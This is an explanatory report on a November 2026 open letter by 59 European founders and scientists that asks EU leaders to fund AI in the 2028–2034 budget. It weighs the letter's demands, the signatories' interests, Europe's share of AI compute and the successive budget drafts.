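# The open letter "Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution" (November 2026)

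## What does the letter ask for, and who is behind it?

On 18 November 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists calling themselves The54 released an open letter about artificial intelligence (AI), titled "An Urgent Call: Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution". They addressed it to the heads of state and government of the European Union's 27 member countries, to European Council President António Costa, and to European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Their press office sent the text to the technology news site The Next Web, where Stanciuc (2026) summarised it the same day in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*. Euronews published *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026) at about the same time.

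The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) argues that Europe has entered a technological revolution with a fraction of its rivals' capital, compute and capacity to grow companies. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. The rivals are the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The signatories think the gap widens every quarter. Unless leaders act at once, they expect Europe to lose economic competitiveness and its technological sovereignty, which is the ability to develop or obtain key technology without depending on a foreign state or company.

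The letter contains five groups of demands. One is tied to a date because the EU was negotiating its 2028–2034 budget when the letter came out.

### How the EU agrees on seven years of spending

In the European Council, the 27 heads of state and government meet to set the EU's direction, but they pass no laws. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU legislation and manages programmes such as the research fund. Citizens directly elect the 720 members of the European Parliament, which amends and votes on laws together with the Council of the European Union. The Council of the European Union is separate from the European Council and consists of ministers from the national governments. Member states take turns chairing it for six months, and Ireland held the chair in the second half of 2026.

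The EU plans its spending seven years at a time. The plan, called the multiannual financial framework, caps spending by area, and each yearly budget has to fit under the caps. The current plan ends in 2027.

The Commission first proposes a new long-term budget, as it did in July 2025 for 2028–2034. The country chairing the Council then redrafts the proposal with new figures as the governments bargain. The heads of state and government settle the totals by consensus in the European Council, and the Council then turns the deal into law. Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires a unanimous vote in the Council and the consent of a majority of all members of Parliament (361 of 720). Parliament can accept or refuse the text but cannot amend it. Separate laws set up the individual programmes, and most of those need only a qualified majority of governments and a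 majority in Parliament.

Any one of the 27 leaders can block the whole budget, and new money for AI has to come from cuts to farm or regional funding or from higher national contributions, so the heads of government are the natural people to write to. The signatories did not address Parliament, although the budget also needs its consent.

The letter says, "What is not secured in this budget will not exist before 2035." This overstates how fixed EU spending is. Governments can revise the budget's caps halfway through, as they did in February 2024 for the 2021–2027 budget, mainly to pay for aid to Ukraine. The EU's best-known AI spending plan also came partway through a budget. In February 2025, the fifth year of the current budget, von der Leyen announced public money for AI gigafactories, very large AI data centres that combine EU support with private capital. National budgets, which are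 many times larger than the EU's, follow their own calendars.

Still, the signatories have a point that a fund of the size they want is much easier to create at the start of a budget than in year four. Raising a cap midway requires unanimity again, and moving money under an existing cap means taking it from a programme that already has defenders. But there was a little more time than their tone suggests. For the 2021–2027 budget, leaders settled the totals in July 2020 and the law followed that December, two weeks before the budget began. On that timetable, November 2026 was early. The leaders were trying to move faster this time, and had planned a special budget summit for 26–27 November, according to *Unijna „Lista 54”. Polska inicjatywa w sprawie AI ma obudzić Europę* (2026), a report in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. Nauka w Polsce's *UE/ Apel noblistów do unijnych przywódców* (2026)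 likewise describes a Thursday summit in Brussels on the new budget. The letter came out eight days before the summit.

### The five demands

The signatories want simpler rules for companies. They welcome the first Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that simplified and delayed parts of the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), and ask for binding simplification at the end of the EU's current review of its whole digital rulebook. They also want a "28th regime", an optional set of EU-wide company rules that a firm could choose instead of one of the 27 national ones. A founder could then incorporate once and work under the same rules everywhere. The signatories also want every member state to treat employee stock options the same way. These options give employees the right to buy shares in their employer later at a price fixed today, and young companies use them to attract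 people they cannot yet pay well. Member states now tax and regulate them differently, and a common approach would need the agreement of national governments, which are reluctant to give up tax powers.

The signatories write that Europe must always protect human safety and fundamental rights and, in the next sentence, that protection cannot mean burying innovators in bureaucracy. They don't name any provision to repeal in this chapter, so a reader cannot tell which existing protections they would count as bureaucracy.

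**Help for growing companies.** The signatories think too many Europeans start their companies in the United States or move them there when they need a later round of money. To help founders start in Europe, they want easier terms for using inventions that universities and institutes own, lighter regulation and access to compute. For scale-ups (young companies past their first stage that need large sums to grow), they ask the EU to steer Europeans' savings, through pension funds and insurers, into funds that finance such companies, and to complete the single market for capital. They also want governments to become anchor customers, whose large early orders give a young company steady income.

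The same chapter has a passage on data that the press mostly overlooked. The signatories consider open data as important as compute and capital. They ask for funding for open datasets and for legal certainty on the reuse of publicly available data. Such reuse is disputed because AI developers train models on text, images and recordings that other people made and often still own.

**AI money in the budget.** The newspapers led with this demand, and Rzeczpospolita moved it from third place in the signatories' list to first. The signatories want a dedicated allocation for AI in two parts of the EU's 2028–2034 budget. One is the European Competitiveness Fund, a new fund the Commission has proposed for strategic technologies and industry. The other is the EU's main research programme, now called Horizon Europe, whose next edition officials often call FP10. The signatories want the allocation to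 attract several times its own size in private investment. Until it exists, they want the EU to direct its current IT budgets towards European AI providers.

The signatories justify their request by comparing the tens of billions of euros for AI gigafactories with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are investing in AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. "We cannot win a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets," they write. But they are comparing a public programme that runs over several years with what private companies spend from their own revenue and borrowing in a single year. No plausible EU budget could match the American figure, and the signatories seem to know this, since they ask for public money that would "unlock" private money. It is harder to show that public money would have this effect, and they offer no evidence for it in the letter.

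**Flagship institutes.** The signatories argue that many of the best AI researchers are educated in Europe but do their best work for foreign companies. They want well-funded European institutes that work only on AI, are guided by scientific excellence, and are independent of politics and industry. The EU and its member states would jointly fund the institutes for the long term and guarantee them access to compute. The signatories name the ELLIS Institutes as a model. These grew out of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network that European machine-learning researchers started in 2018. The signatories also want the institutes to work closely with European technology companies, but do not explain how to combine this with independence from industry, with which it is in some tension.

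**Yearly targets.** In the last chapter, "A Strategy to Compete and Win", the signatories complain that Europe has settled for regulating what others invent. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) summarises their remedy as a standing agenda with published targets for investment, compute, talent and adoption, which the leaders would review every year. Rzeczpospolita adds that the targets would have to be measurable and that the Commission and the European Council would adopt them. This is the cheapest of the five demands and the quickest to grant, since the European Council could do most of it with a paragraph in the written conclusions of its next meeting.

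### A demand for money without a sum

The signatories say the allocation should be "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing", but they never specify an amount.

The letter lacks a measurable request like the one 72 Nobel laureates made five days earlier, on 13 November, when they also wrote to the European Council about the 2028–2034 budget. In Initiative for Science in Europe's *Nobel laureates call on European leaders to safeguard the future* (2026), they ask for at least €200 billion for the research framework programme. The Commission had proposed €175 billion, and Ireland proposed about €158 billion in its redraft of 10 October. Once the leaders have settled the budget, readers can compare the agreed sum with the laureates' request.

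Nobody can do that for The54. A government that wants to claim success can call almost any budget line "dedicated" and "ambitious". AI spending is also hard to separate from other spending. A chip factory, a supercomputer, a robotics grant and a hospital project that uses machine learning could all count, or none of them, and the total would vary by billions depending on who counts. Either a figure or a definition would have made the signatories' demand stronger.

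Disagreement may explain why the letter names neither a sum nor a programme to cut. The 59 people behind it come from countries that pay into the EU budget and countries that mostly receive from it, so they would probably have found it hard to agree on a sum and harder still to agree on whose programme should shrink to make room. Whatever the reason, the letter puts pressure on leaders to do something about AI in the budget but leaves them largely free to decide what.

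### Two dates and two head counts

The sources disagree about when the letter appeared and about how many people signed it.

The group's website gives the publication date as 15 October 2026, but Stanciuc and IO+ both put the release on Wednesday 18 November, the day Euronews ran its story. Kostanic (2026) writes "late November" in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, an article for The Recursive, a site that covers start-ups in Central and Eastern Europe. The group probably finished the text in mid-October and held it until the budget summit was close. Stanciuc calls the timing deliberate. The discrepancy makes little difference to the substance, because both dates fall after Ireland's redraft of 10 October. The signatories were asking for new money when the draft under negotiation already shrank the research programme they wanted to use.

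The letter seems to have 59 signatories, although the group behind it is called The54. The name stands for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, and the banner on the group's site still describes it that way. The EU has 27 member states, so the plan was presumably one of each per country. In the text, the signatories call themselves a coalition of 59, and the Polish outlet Money.pl gives the same number in *Pilny apel do władz UE. Podpis złożył m.in. Brzoska* (2026). Kostanic counts 30 entrepreneurs and 29 scientists, which would mean that the group exceeded its plan by three entrepreneurs and two scientists and kept the name. Rzeczpospolita reports exactly 27 scientists and 27 founders and company leaders, but it seems to have based those figures on the name.

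### Who started it

The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita calls Piotr Sankowski the letter's initiator. Sankowski is a professor at the University of Warsaw and directs the IDEAS Research Institute, a publicly funded AI institute in the city. The newspaper says he is the only scientist from Poland to have won four grants from the European Research Council, the EU body that funds individual researchers on scientific merit. For years he has argued in public that Europe should keep its technical talent and build up computing capacity for science, and the letter includes both ideas.

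Sankowski describes his role more modestly. He told Kostanic that the group works in a distributed way and currently has no single leader or spokesperson, and she reports that he belonged to the small core that started it. Both accounts can be true, since a person can start something without running it. But if a government wanted to negotiate over the demands, or a critic wanted to know what the signatories mean by a "European AI provider", it is unclear who could answer for all 59.

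IO+ reports that the group's website describes it as an informal, non-partisan collective that began as a grassroots effort. The organisers, however, invited each signatory personally, choosing people for their record in building European technology companies or in AI research, and then closed the list. Others can support the idea without signing, and Rzeczpospolita mentions Sebastian Kondracki, who helped create the Polish language model Bielik, as one supporter. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, urged other leaders to back the initiative and called an AI summit in Warsaw, which Interia Biznes' *Donald Tusk zapowiada szczyt w Warszawie. "Rewolucja AI nie będzie czekać"* (2026) describes as a response to the appeal.

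The number of signatures on an open petition gives at least a rough idea of how many people agree. The 59 on this letter don't, because the organisers chose whom to invite and nobody else can add a name. The total also doesn't show how many others they asked. The list is good evidence that some very accomplished Europeans hold these views, but poor evidence of what European founders or AI researchers think in general.

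### The best-known signatories

Yann LeCun is the most famous of the scientists. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks. He led AI research for many years at Meta, the American owner of Facebook, and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up he founded in Paris. He is therefore an example of both situations the letter describes, a European doing much of his work for a foreign company and a founder starting a company in Europe.

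Philippe Aghion, a French economist, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. He helped develop the theory that growth comes from innovation, with new firms and products replacing old ones. In 2024 he co-chaired a commission on AI for the French government that called for a large increase in national spending, so he already held this position when he signed the letter.

Sepp Hochreiter, of the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, invented long short-term memory with Jürgen Schmidhuber. This type of neural network was for years the standard tool for speech recognition and machine translation. Bernhard Schölkopf is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and one of the founders of ELLIS. Rzeczpospolita also names Max Welling, a professor at the University of Amsterdam and a former vice president at the American chip company Qualcomm. He founded CuspAI, a start-up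 that uses AI to search for new materials.

The entrepreneurs run different kinds of businesses. Mati Staniszewski co-founded ElevenLabs, which generates synthetic speech. Anton Osika heads Lovable, a Stockholm company whose product builds software from plain-language descriptions. Jarosław Kutyłowski founded DeepL, a translation service in Cologne. Octave Klaba founded OVHcloud, a French company that rents out servers and computing capacity. Rafał Brzoska founded InPost, which operates parcel lockers and uses AI more than it develops it. All of them except Osika have Polish roots, which fits what Rzeczpospolita reports about the letter's origin. But Kostanic also names Silvio Kutić of the Croatian communications company Infobip, Hristo Borisov of the Bulgarian payments company Payhawk and Vytautas Savickas of Source, and she, Stanciuc and IO+ all report that the signatories cover the whole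 EU.

### What the signatories stand to gain

Most of the letter's demands would help the founders and researchers who make them, as one would expect in a letter about their own work. They have much more at stake in some demands than in others.

The clearest case is procurement, because OVHcloud would be an obvious supplier of computing capacity if the EU directed its IT budgets towards European AI providers. DeepL sells translation, which the EU institutions need because they work in 24 official languages. More public money for AI infrastructure would also bring customers to OVHcloud. How much any firm would gain depends on the definition of "European", which the signatories leave open. ElevenLabs, for example, has Polish founders but is incorporated in the United States, so it would qualify under a rule based on the founders' nationality but might not under one based on the company's seat.

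The signatories offer the ELLIS Institutes as the model for new, lasting public funding of flagship institutes. Schölkopf was the founding scientific director of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, and Hochreiter and Welling have also held positions in the ELLIS network. Sankowski directs a national AI institute of the kind that might become a flagship. These four are among the people who know best how such institutes work, but they would also be applying for the money.

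The proposals on company law and stock options would benefit a wider group of companies. Lovable, DeepL and their competitors would all save on lawyers and could offer shares to staff in several countries on the same terms. Brzoska's interest in lighter rules is also on public record, since in 2025 he led a group of business people who drew up deregulation proposals at Tusk's request. Pension money for scale-ups would make it easier for several signatories' companies to raise their next funding round. The demand for legal certainty on public data would favour anyone who trains models, possibly at the expense of writers, performers and publishers. Those groups have no obvious place among people invited for building technology companies or doing AI research.

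Aghion has the least to gain directly because he has no AI company to promote to the Commission, and his support gives the economic argument some independence. But his Nobel prize for explaining growth does not show that he is right about the share of an EU fund that should go to AI, and he gives no calculation for that share in the letter.

The signatories' personal interests don't settle whether the demands are right. A founder can profit from a rule change that is also good for everyone else, and whether different national rules on stock options drive engineers away doesn't depend on who the 59 signatories are. Personal interest may also come with knowledge. Staniszewski has raised money from American investors, so he can explain why founders go to them better than most officials can.

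The signatories' interests matter in deciding which demands to check hardest. Some demands benefit the signatories only if they work. Stock options are worthless unless the company grows, and a scale-up fund that picks bad companies loses savers' money and eventually its supporters. Other demands benefit the recipient even if they don't work. A supplier that wins a contract because it is European gets paid whether or not its product is the best on offer, and an institute with guaranteed long-term funding keeps its budget even in bad years. The signatories' confidence counts for less on these demands, and a government would want evidence from elsewhere, such as how past preferences for domestic suppliers affected quality and price, or where researchers from existing institutes went to work afterwards.

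## How far behind the United States and China is Europe in AI?

All five of the letter's demands rest on the claim that Europe is far behind in AI and falls further behind every quarter. The letter opens with this claim but gives no figures for it, so readers have to check it against other data. Europe's position depends heavily on the measure. It is very far behind the United States in computing capacity and frontier models, about level in the share of firms that use AI, and ahead in the number of research papers. China, the other rival in the letter, is also far behind the United States in computing capacity.

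### Where the chips are

Kostanic reports that the EU accounted for roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, and the United States for about 72%. She credits Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI chips, models and data centres. The American figure matches the one in Epoch's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched on 27 October 2026. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips that China makes itself. That summary gives no EU share, but Kostanic's 5% covers the same years and very probably comes from the explorer. The remaining 13% or so went to other countries, including Britain, Japan and the Gulf states.

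Epoch's researchers use a bottleneck in the chip trade to trace where AI chips go. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the bare chip to its memory and connections, and customs records show where the chips go next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the method. It wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, but its totals agree with Epoch's own.

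The explorer therefore counts machines in the country where they arrive, and it can miss chips that are later moved elsewhere. For instance, Epoch's analysts noticed that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the mismatch. Arrival records also don't show who owns or uses a machine.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, sort each country's positions in the AI supply chain by where the company has its headquarters and by where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through work done on its territory. They warn that neither hosting the headquarters nor hosting the work is enough to give a government control.

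Europe's 5% is smaller when counted by owner. *AI is rewiring global trade*, a study by the credit insurer Allianz Trade, estimates that American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) control 35% of European computing capacity and nearly half of the planned additions. If the same proportion held for AI chips, European owners would have a little over 3% of the world's AI compute. The real figure could well be lower, because the Allianz estimate covers data centres of every kind and hyperscalers buy AI chips more heavily than other owners. By Epoch's count, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

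But ownership is a strict measure. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. A European company that rents compute from American companies does the same, except that its suppliers answer to a foreign government.

China's share depends even more on the counting method. 何 reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because export controls have left it relying on weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead and puts Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which another Epoch study estimates at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a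 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The middle estimate would be a third of all Chinese compute, so adding it would raise China's share to between 7% and 8%.

The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of compute at 11.5% when measured in gigawatts and around 5% when measured in H100-equivalents. The share in gigawatts is higher because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

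| Measure | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, by location (何) | 18% |
| Electric power, by owner (Europe 2031) | 11.5% |
| Computing power, by location (Epoch AI) | about 10% |
| Computing power, by owner, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | just over 5% |

Only the third row is comparable with Kostanic's figure of 5% for the EU. On that measure, China has about twice as much compute as the EU, and the United States has about fourteen times as much.

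The EU figure is rough. Europe 2031 and *AI preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also use 5%, but for the whole continent. The Nordic countries host most of Europe's AI compute today, and one of them, Norway, is outside the EU, as is Britain. The EU's share must therefore be smaller than Europe's, so at least one of the 5% figures must be generously rounded.

### Compute against the size of the economy

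A large economy would have more chips than a small one even if neither were ahead in AI. Dividing each region's share of compute by its share of world output adjusts for this. The output shares below are rounded from International Monetary Fund figures for 2025, at market exchange rates.

| Region | Share of AI compute | Share of world output | Compute share ÷ output share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 26% | 2.8 |
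| China | 10% | 17% | 0.6 |
| European Union | 5% | 18% | 0.3 |

A result of 1 would mean that compute is in proportion to the economy. The United States has nearly three times its proportional share and the EU less than a third. Compared with the EU, the United States has about ten times as much AI compute per euro of output, and China about twice as much. Market exchange rates are the better choice for measuring output here because chips sell at world prices in dollars. Adjusting for local prices would make the Chinese economy look larger and so narrow the gap between China and the EU.

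There is no obvious reason why the ratio should be 1, because AI data centres, like aluminium smelters, go where electricity is cheap and permits come quickly. A Portuguese bank can rent a machine in Virginia, and the distance matters very little. The low European ratio is more worrying to anyone who fears that Washington might one day restrict access. Europe 2031 raises this concern, arguing that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that had a meaningful share of the world's compute.

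### How good are European models?

Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) write in *AI power play*, for Euronews, that the United States has produced 40 foundation models, China 15 and all of Europe three. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. These are the numbers that Stanford University's AI Index gave for 2024, and they cover only "notable" models, which Epoch's staff selected for reasons such as a record test result, heavy citation or wide use. They cannot be totals, since the French company Mistral alone has released more than three. The count is two years old, and it shows who was active in 2024 without ranking anyone by quality.

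On a personal data site, Dror Poleg uses the same Epoch database more informatively, by adding up the estimated compute used to train each model. In data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the training compute of frontier models. Europe's share is very small, even though Poleg credits European partners in joint projects by splitting models with developers in several countries equally between those countries.

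Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. When it released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, the company reported that the model had entered the LMArena ranking sixth among open models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download. On LMArena, users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Chinese open models and the leading American closed ones ranked higher. That ranking came a year before the letter drew press attention, a long time in this field, but Poleg's figures don't show that any European developer has since trained a model on the leaders' scale.

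Kostanic's headline makes a harsher claim, that Europe has 35 national large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and none is competitive. The headline is for an interview with Sankowski, who blames national silos for holding Europe back, so it is hardly independent. World rankings of general ability may also be the wrong test for some of the 35. Bielik's makers, for example, built it to handle Polish well, and such a ranking would not show whether they succeeded. Still, Sankowski's complaint about duplication seems right for frontier models, because 35 separate efforts are a poor way for a region with about a twentieth of the world's compute to build them.

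Rankings of general chatbots also leave out speech and translation, where ElevenLabs and DeepL compete with the largest American companies. And a model's performance depends on more than compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and comparable results on several benchmarks. The American non-profit institute that developed it achieved this by carefully choosing and cleaning its training data. A well-run European institute could do the same, although comparable results on several benchmarks fall far short of matching a frontier model at everything its customers pay for.

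### Papers and everyday use

Europe looks much stronger in published research. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford's index, Chinese institutions produced about 23% of the world's AI publications in 2023, European ones about 15%, and American ones less than either. European papers received about 21% of citations, close to China's 23% and well above the American 13%.

The order is different for the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023, where American institutions contributed to 50 and Chinese institutions to 34. A simple count of papers gives a minor conference paper the same weight as a discovery that changes how everyone trains models. It also misses research that the leading companies, most of them American, keep secret. The publication figures therefore support the signatories' claim that Europe is good at producing ideas, but they are weaker evidence of whether it is close to the frontier.

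The best European source on AI use is Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It asks firms with ten or more employees whether they use at least one of several AI technologies, such as text analysis, speech recognition or image generation. The share of firms using at least one rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. That year it was 42% in Denmark, about 8% in Poland, where the letter began, and about 5% in Romania.

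The EU's 20% isn't directly comparable with the figure of about 18% that the US Census Bureau reported around the end of 2025, because the Bureau includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less, and asks only about the previous two weeks. A better comparison comes from the European Investment Bank, which asked firms in the EU and the US the same questions in 2025. It found that nearly equal shares used generative AI, a little over a third in each, though the American users had spread it across more parts of their business. China has no official series that uses Eurostat's definition.

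The adoption figures matter to the signatories' warning about competitiveness, but how much depends on who gains most from AI. Europe could do reasonably well with American models if most of the economic gain goes to firms that use AI well, as long as American companies sell the models on acceptable terms. But if most of the gain goes to those who build the models and own the chips, adoption will not make up for Europe's shortage of both. Economists do not yet know how the gains will divide, though the signatories write as if this were known.

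### Does the gap grow every quarter?

The gap between the United States and the EU in the amount of compute is growing. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world buys 100 units in one quarter, then at the shares above the United States gets 72 and the EU gets 5, so the gap grows by 67 units. Three months later the world buys about 126 units, and the gap grows by another 84, even with both shares unchanged. The gap would stop growing only if the EU installed as much in a quarter as the United States did.

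Stanford HAI's 2026 report puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 5% of that is about 860,000. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the American company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

There is decent but patchy evidence that Europe's share of AI compute is falling. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, against 72% for the whole period since 2022. Everyone else's share therefore fell from 28% to 22%, but that doesn't show how much of the loss was European. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at 5% now, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025, though part of that drop could come from a change of method.

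Comparing the ratio of 72 to 5 with older data can be misleading because the methods differ. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* reports that the United States had 17 times the EU's AI computing capacity in 2025, while 72 to 5 is a ratio of only about 14, which could give the false impression that Europe is catching up. The 2025 ratio comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which counted known clusters of chips by location. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the database that grew out of that study, covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Epoch has since retired it.

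Trade figures are more useful, because they are measured the same way for both sides every year. Allianz Trade's economists find that American imports of AI-related goods have tripled since 2023, while Europe's have risen by 40%, so American imports have more than doubled relative to European ones. A study by the consultancy Oxford Economics, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, finds that EU imports of AI hardware have been flat over the last few years, while American imports have risen sharply since 2024. The two studies disagree about whether European imports grew, perhaps because they include different goods, but both find that American imports grew faster.

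Neither study is enough to confirm the letter's phrase "every quarter". Economists at the US Federal Reserve (2026) have a monthly series of AI computing capacity for the EU, the United States and China that could confirm it, and they describe American capacity as surging in the first half of 2025. But the series, which is based on Epoch's cluster data, ends in July 2025, more than a year before the letter. The signatories could more safely have written "year after year" without making their warning less alarming.

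Epoch's researchers find that the share of the world's AI compute owned by Chinese companies has decreased over time. In chips, then, the clearly widening gap is between the United States and everyone else, including China. The signatories' claim has little support in firms' use of AI, where the European figure more than doubled in two years.

It may even be wrong for compute in the next two years. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028, as data centres already announced open, and then fall back to just above 5% in 2031. The forecast assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. AI World, which tracks such plans, lists 101 AI compute projects in Europe, and the ten largest make up more than half of the planned capacity, so a few delays would make the forecast wrong.

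The 5% starting point also looks high. The forecasters expect Europe to have about 2 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026. They estimate that the world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year and that this grows around 2.2-fold a year, which would make roughly 66 gigawatts by December. Europe's share would then be nearer 3% than 5%, unless their list of data centres misses a lot.

### The more hopeful reading

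The United States depends on European machines to make the chips for its data centres. Manufacturers print the finest circuits on a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the equipment. The Europe 2031 forecasters expect growth in the world's AI compute to slow from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of shortages around EUV. ASML in turn depends on German firms. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, names Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemical producer BASF as companies that would be hit by controls on components for the machines.

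This gives Europe real bargaining power, but Europeans have not been free to use it. CERRE recounts how Washington pressed the Netherlands, against ASML's wishes, to stop exports of high-end machines to China, and later pressed other European countries to control exports of components. ASML also uses American parts, which gives Washington legal power over its sales. A European threat to withhold machines would also endanger Europe, since the chips in its own data centres come from the same factories in Taiwan. A trade seems more plausible. The Europe 2031 project imagines Europe using its place in the supply chain to obtain more American chips.

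Optimists also point to industrial data. Manufacturing makes up about 15% of the EU's economy and about 10% of the American one, and factories produce records of machines, faults and materials that developers cannot collect from the internet. If the next valuable AI systems run production lines and design materials, European firms own much of the data needed to train them. Nobody knows how much this data is worth, because no statistical office measures it. It is spread across thousands of companies, many of them competitors that do not want to share it. The signatories complain that too much European data "remains fragmented or locked away".

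Europe's technology sector is also growing. Science|Business reports that the EU had attracted $8 billion of private AI investment by autumn 2025, the second most in the world and ahead of China's $5 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates Europe's position because it excludes Chinese state funding and what large Chinese companies spend from their own revenue.

Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...*, reports that Aghion, who signed the letter, the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others published a strategy in September 2026 that aims for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide in 2031, so a 15% share would be about 56 gigawatts that year. The European projects known to its forecasters total almost 21 gigawatts.

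Even if European governments had decided on the rest in 2026, the forecasters think most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031, because large data centres take years to build. Chip factories are already running close to their limits, so the additional chips would have to come out of other buyers' orders. In the forecasters' scenario for a successful European push, the United States' share of the world's compute falls by about nine percentage points, mainly because American companies choose to put more of their data centres in Europe.

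## How much would the EU's 2028–2034 budget spend on AI?

Nobody can give a total yet. Governments are still negotiating the budget, and the Commission never proposed a sum for AI. Its July 2025 draft includes money for research and digital technology that AI projects could compete for, but no line reserved for AI. The letter's 54 signatories are asking the leaders to create such a line inside two funds.

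### The two funds

The European Competitiveness Fund would merge 14 existing EU programmes, including those for digital technology, space and the defence industry. It could give grants, make loans, guarantee loans from other lenders and buy shares in companies. Excluding the research programme, it would have about €234 billion over seven years. The Commission often gives a figure of €409 billion, which includes research. More than half of the €234 billion, about €125 billion, would go to defence, security and space. "Digital leadership" would get about €51.5 billion, which must cover chips, cloud services, quantum technology, cybersecurity and telecoms networks as well as AI.

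The Commission proposed €175 billion for the research framework programme. The programme funds individual scientists selected by the European Research Council, joint projects between institutions in several countries, fellowships, and young companies with risky technology. All of these include work on AI, often in projects that an official would classify as medicine or climate.

A rough estimate is still possible by guessing AI's share of the digital and research money. A third of the digital money would be €17 billion, and a tenth of a research programme that governments had cut to €158 billion would be €16 billion. Together, that would be €33 billion over seven years, or €4.7 billion a year. In the current budget, the Commission has aimed to put about €1 billion a year into AI from its research and digital programmes, so spending would rise almost fivefold without any dedicated line. With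 half those shares, spending would slightly more than double.

A dedicated line would protect AI money from rival claims within the two funds, but an AI quota would make the European Research Council pass over better proposals in physics or biology. In the Competitiveness Fund, a fixed sum could also tie officials to a 2026 plan in a field that changes every few months. Setting only a minimum share for AI would avoid most of the second problem.

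### Each new draft has less for research

Cyprus chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, and its June draft included almost €168 billion for research, according to the Austrian report *EU-Forschungsbudget* (News.at, 2026). Ireland's redraft of 10 October cut this to about €158 billion. Costa presented his own compromise on 21 November, three days after the signatories released their letter. Gaveas (2026), in *Προϋπολογισμός ΕΕ 2028–2034*, calculates that Costa cut the whole budget by €44 billion more than Ireland had.

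| Date | Who | Whole budget | Research programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Commission | €1.98 trillion | €175 billion |
| April 2026 | Parliament | €2.01 trillion, without debt repayment | €200 billion |
| June 2026 | Cyprus | – | almost €168 billion |
| 10 October 2026 | Ireland | about €1.82 trillion | about €158 billion |
| 21 November 2026 | Costa | €1.78 trillion | 57% above the current programme |

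All the sums in the table are in current prices, which include the inflation that officials expect up to 2034. Many reports use constant 2025 prices, which leave out inflation and make the sums about 11% smaller. Público's *Costa propone recortar el presupuesto europeo para 2028-2034 hasta el 10%* (2026), for example, gives Costa's total as €1.58 trillion. The Guild's *Resilience must be built before crisis hits* (2026), a statement by the presidents of research universities, equates €200 billion in current prices with €177 billion in constant ones. At the same rate, Ireland's €158 billion would be worth about €140 billion in 2025 prices.

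Parliament wants €200 billion more than Costa in constant prices, although both totals are given as €1.78 trillion. Parliament's total is in constant prices, according to eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*, while Costa's is in current prices. Parliament's total also excludes repayment of the EU's pandemic debt, about €150 billion, which Costa's apparently includes. With the repayment counted in both totals, the gap is then around €350 billion.

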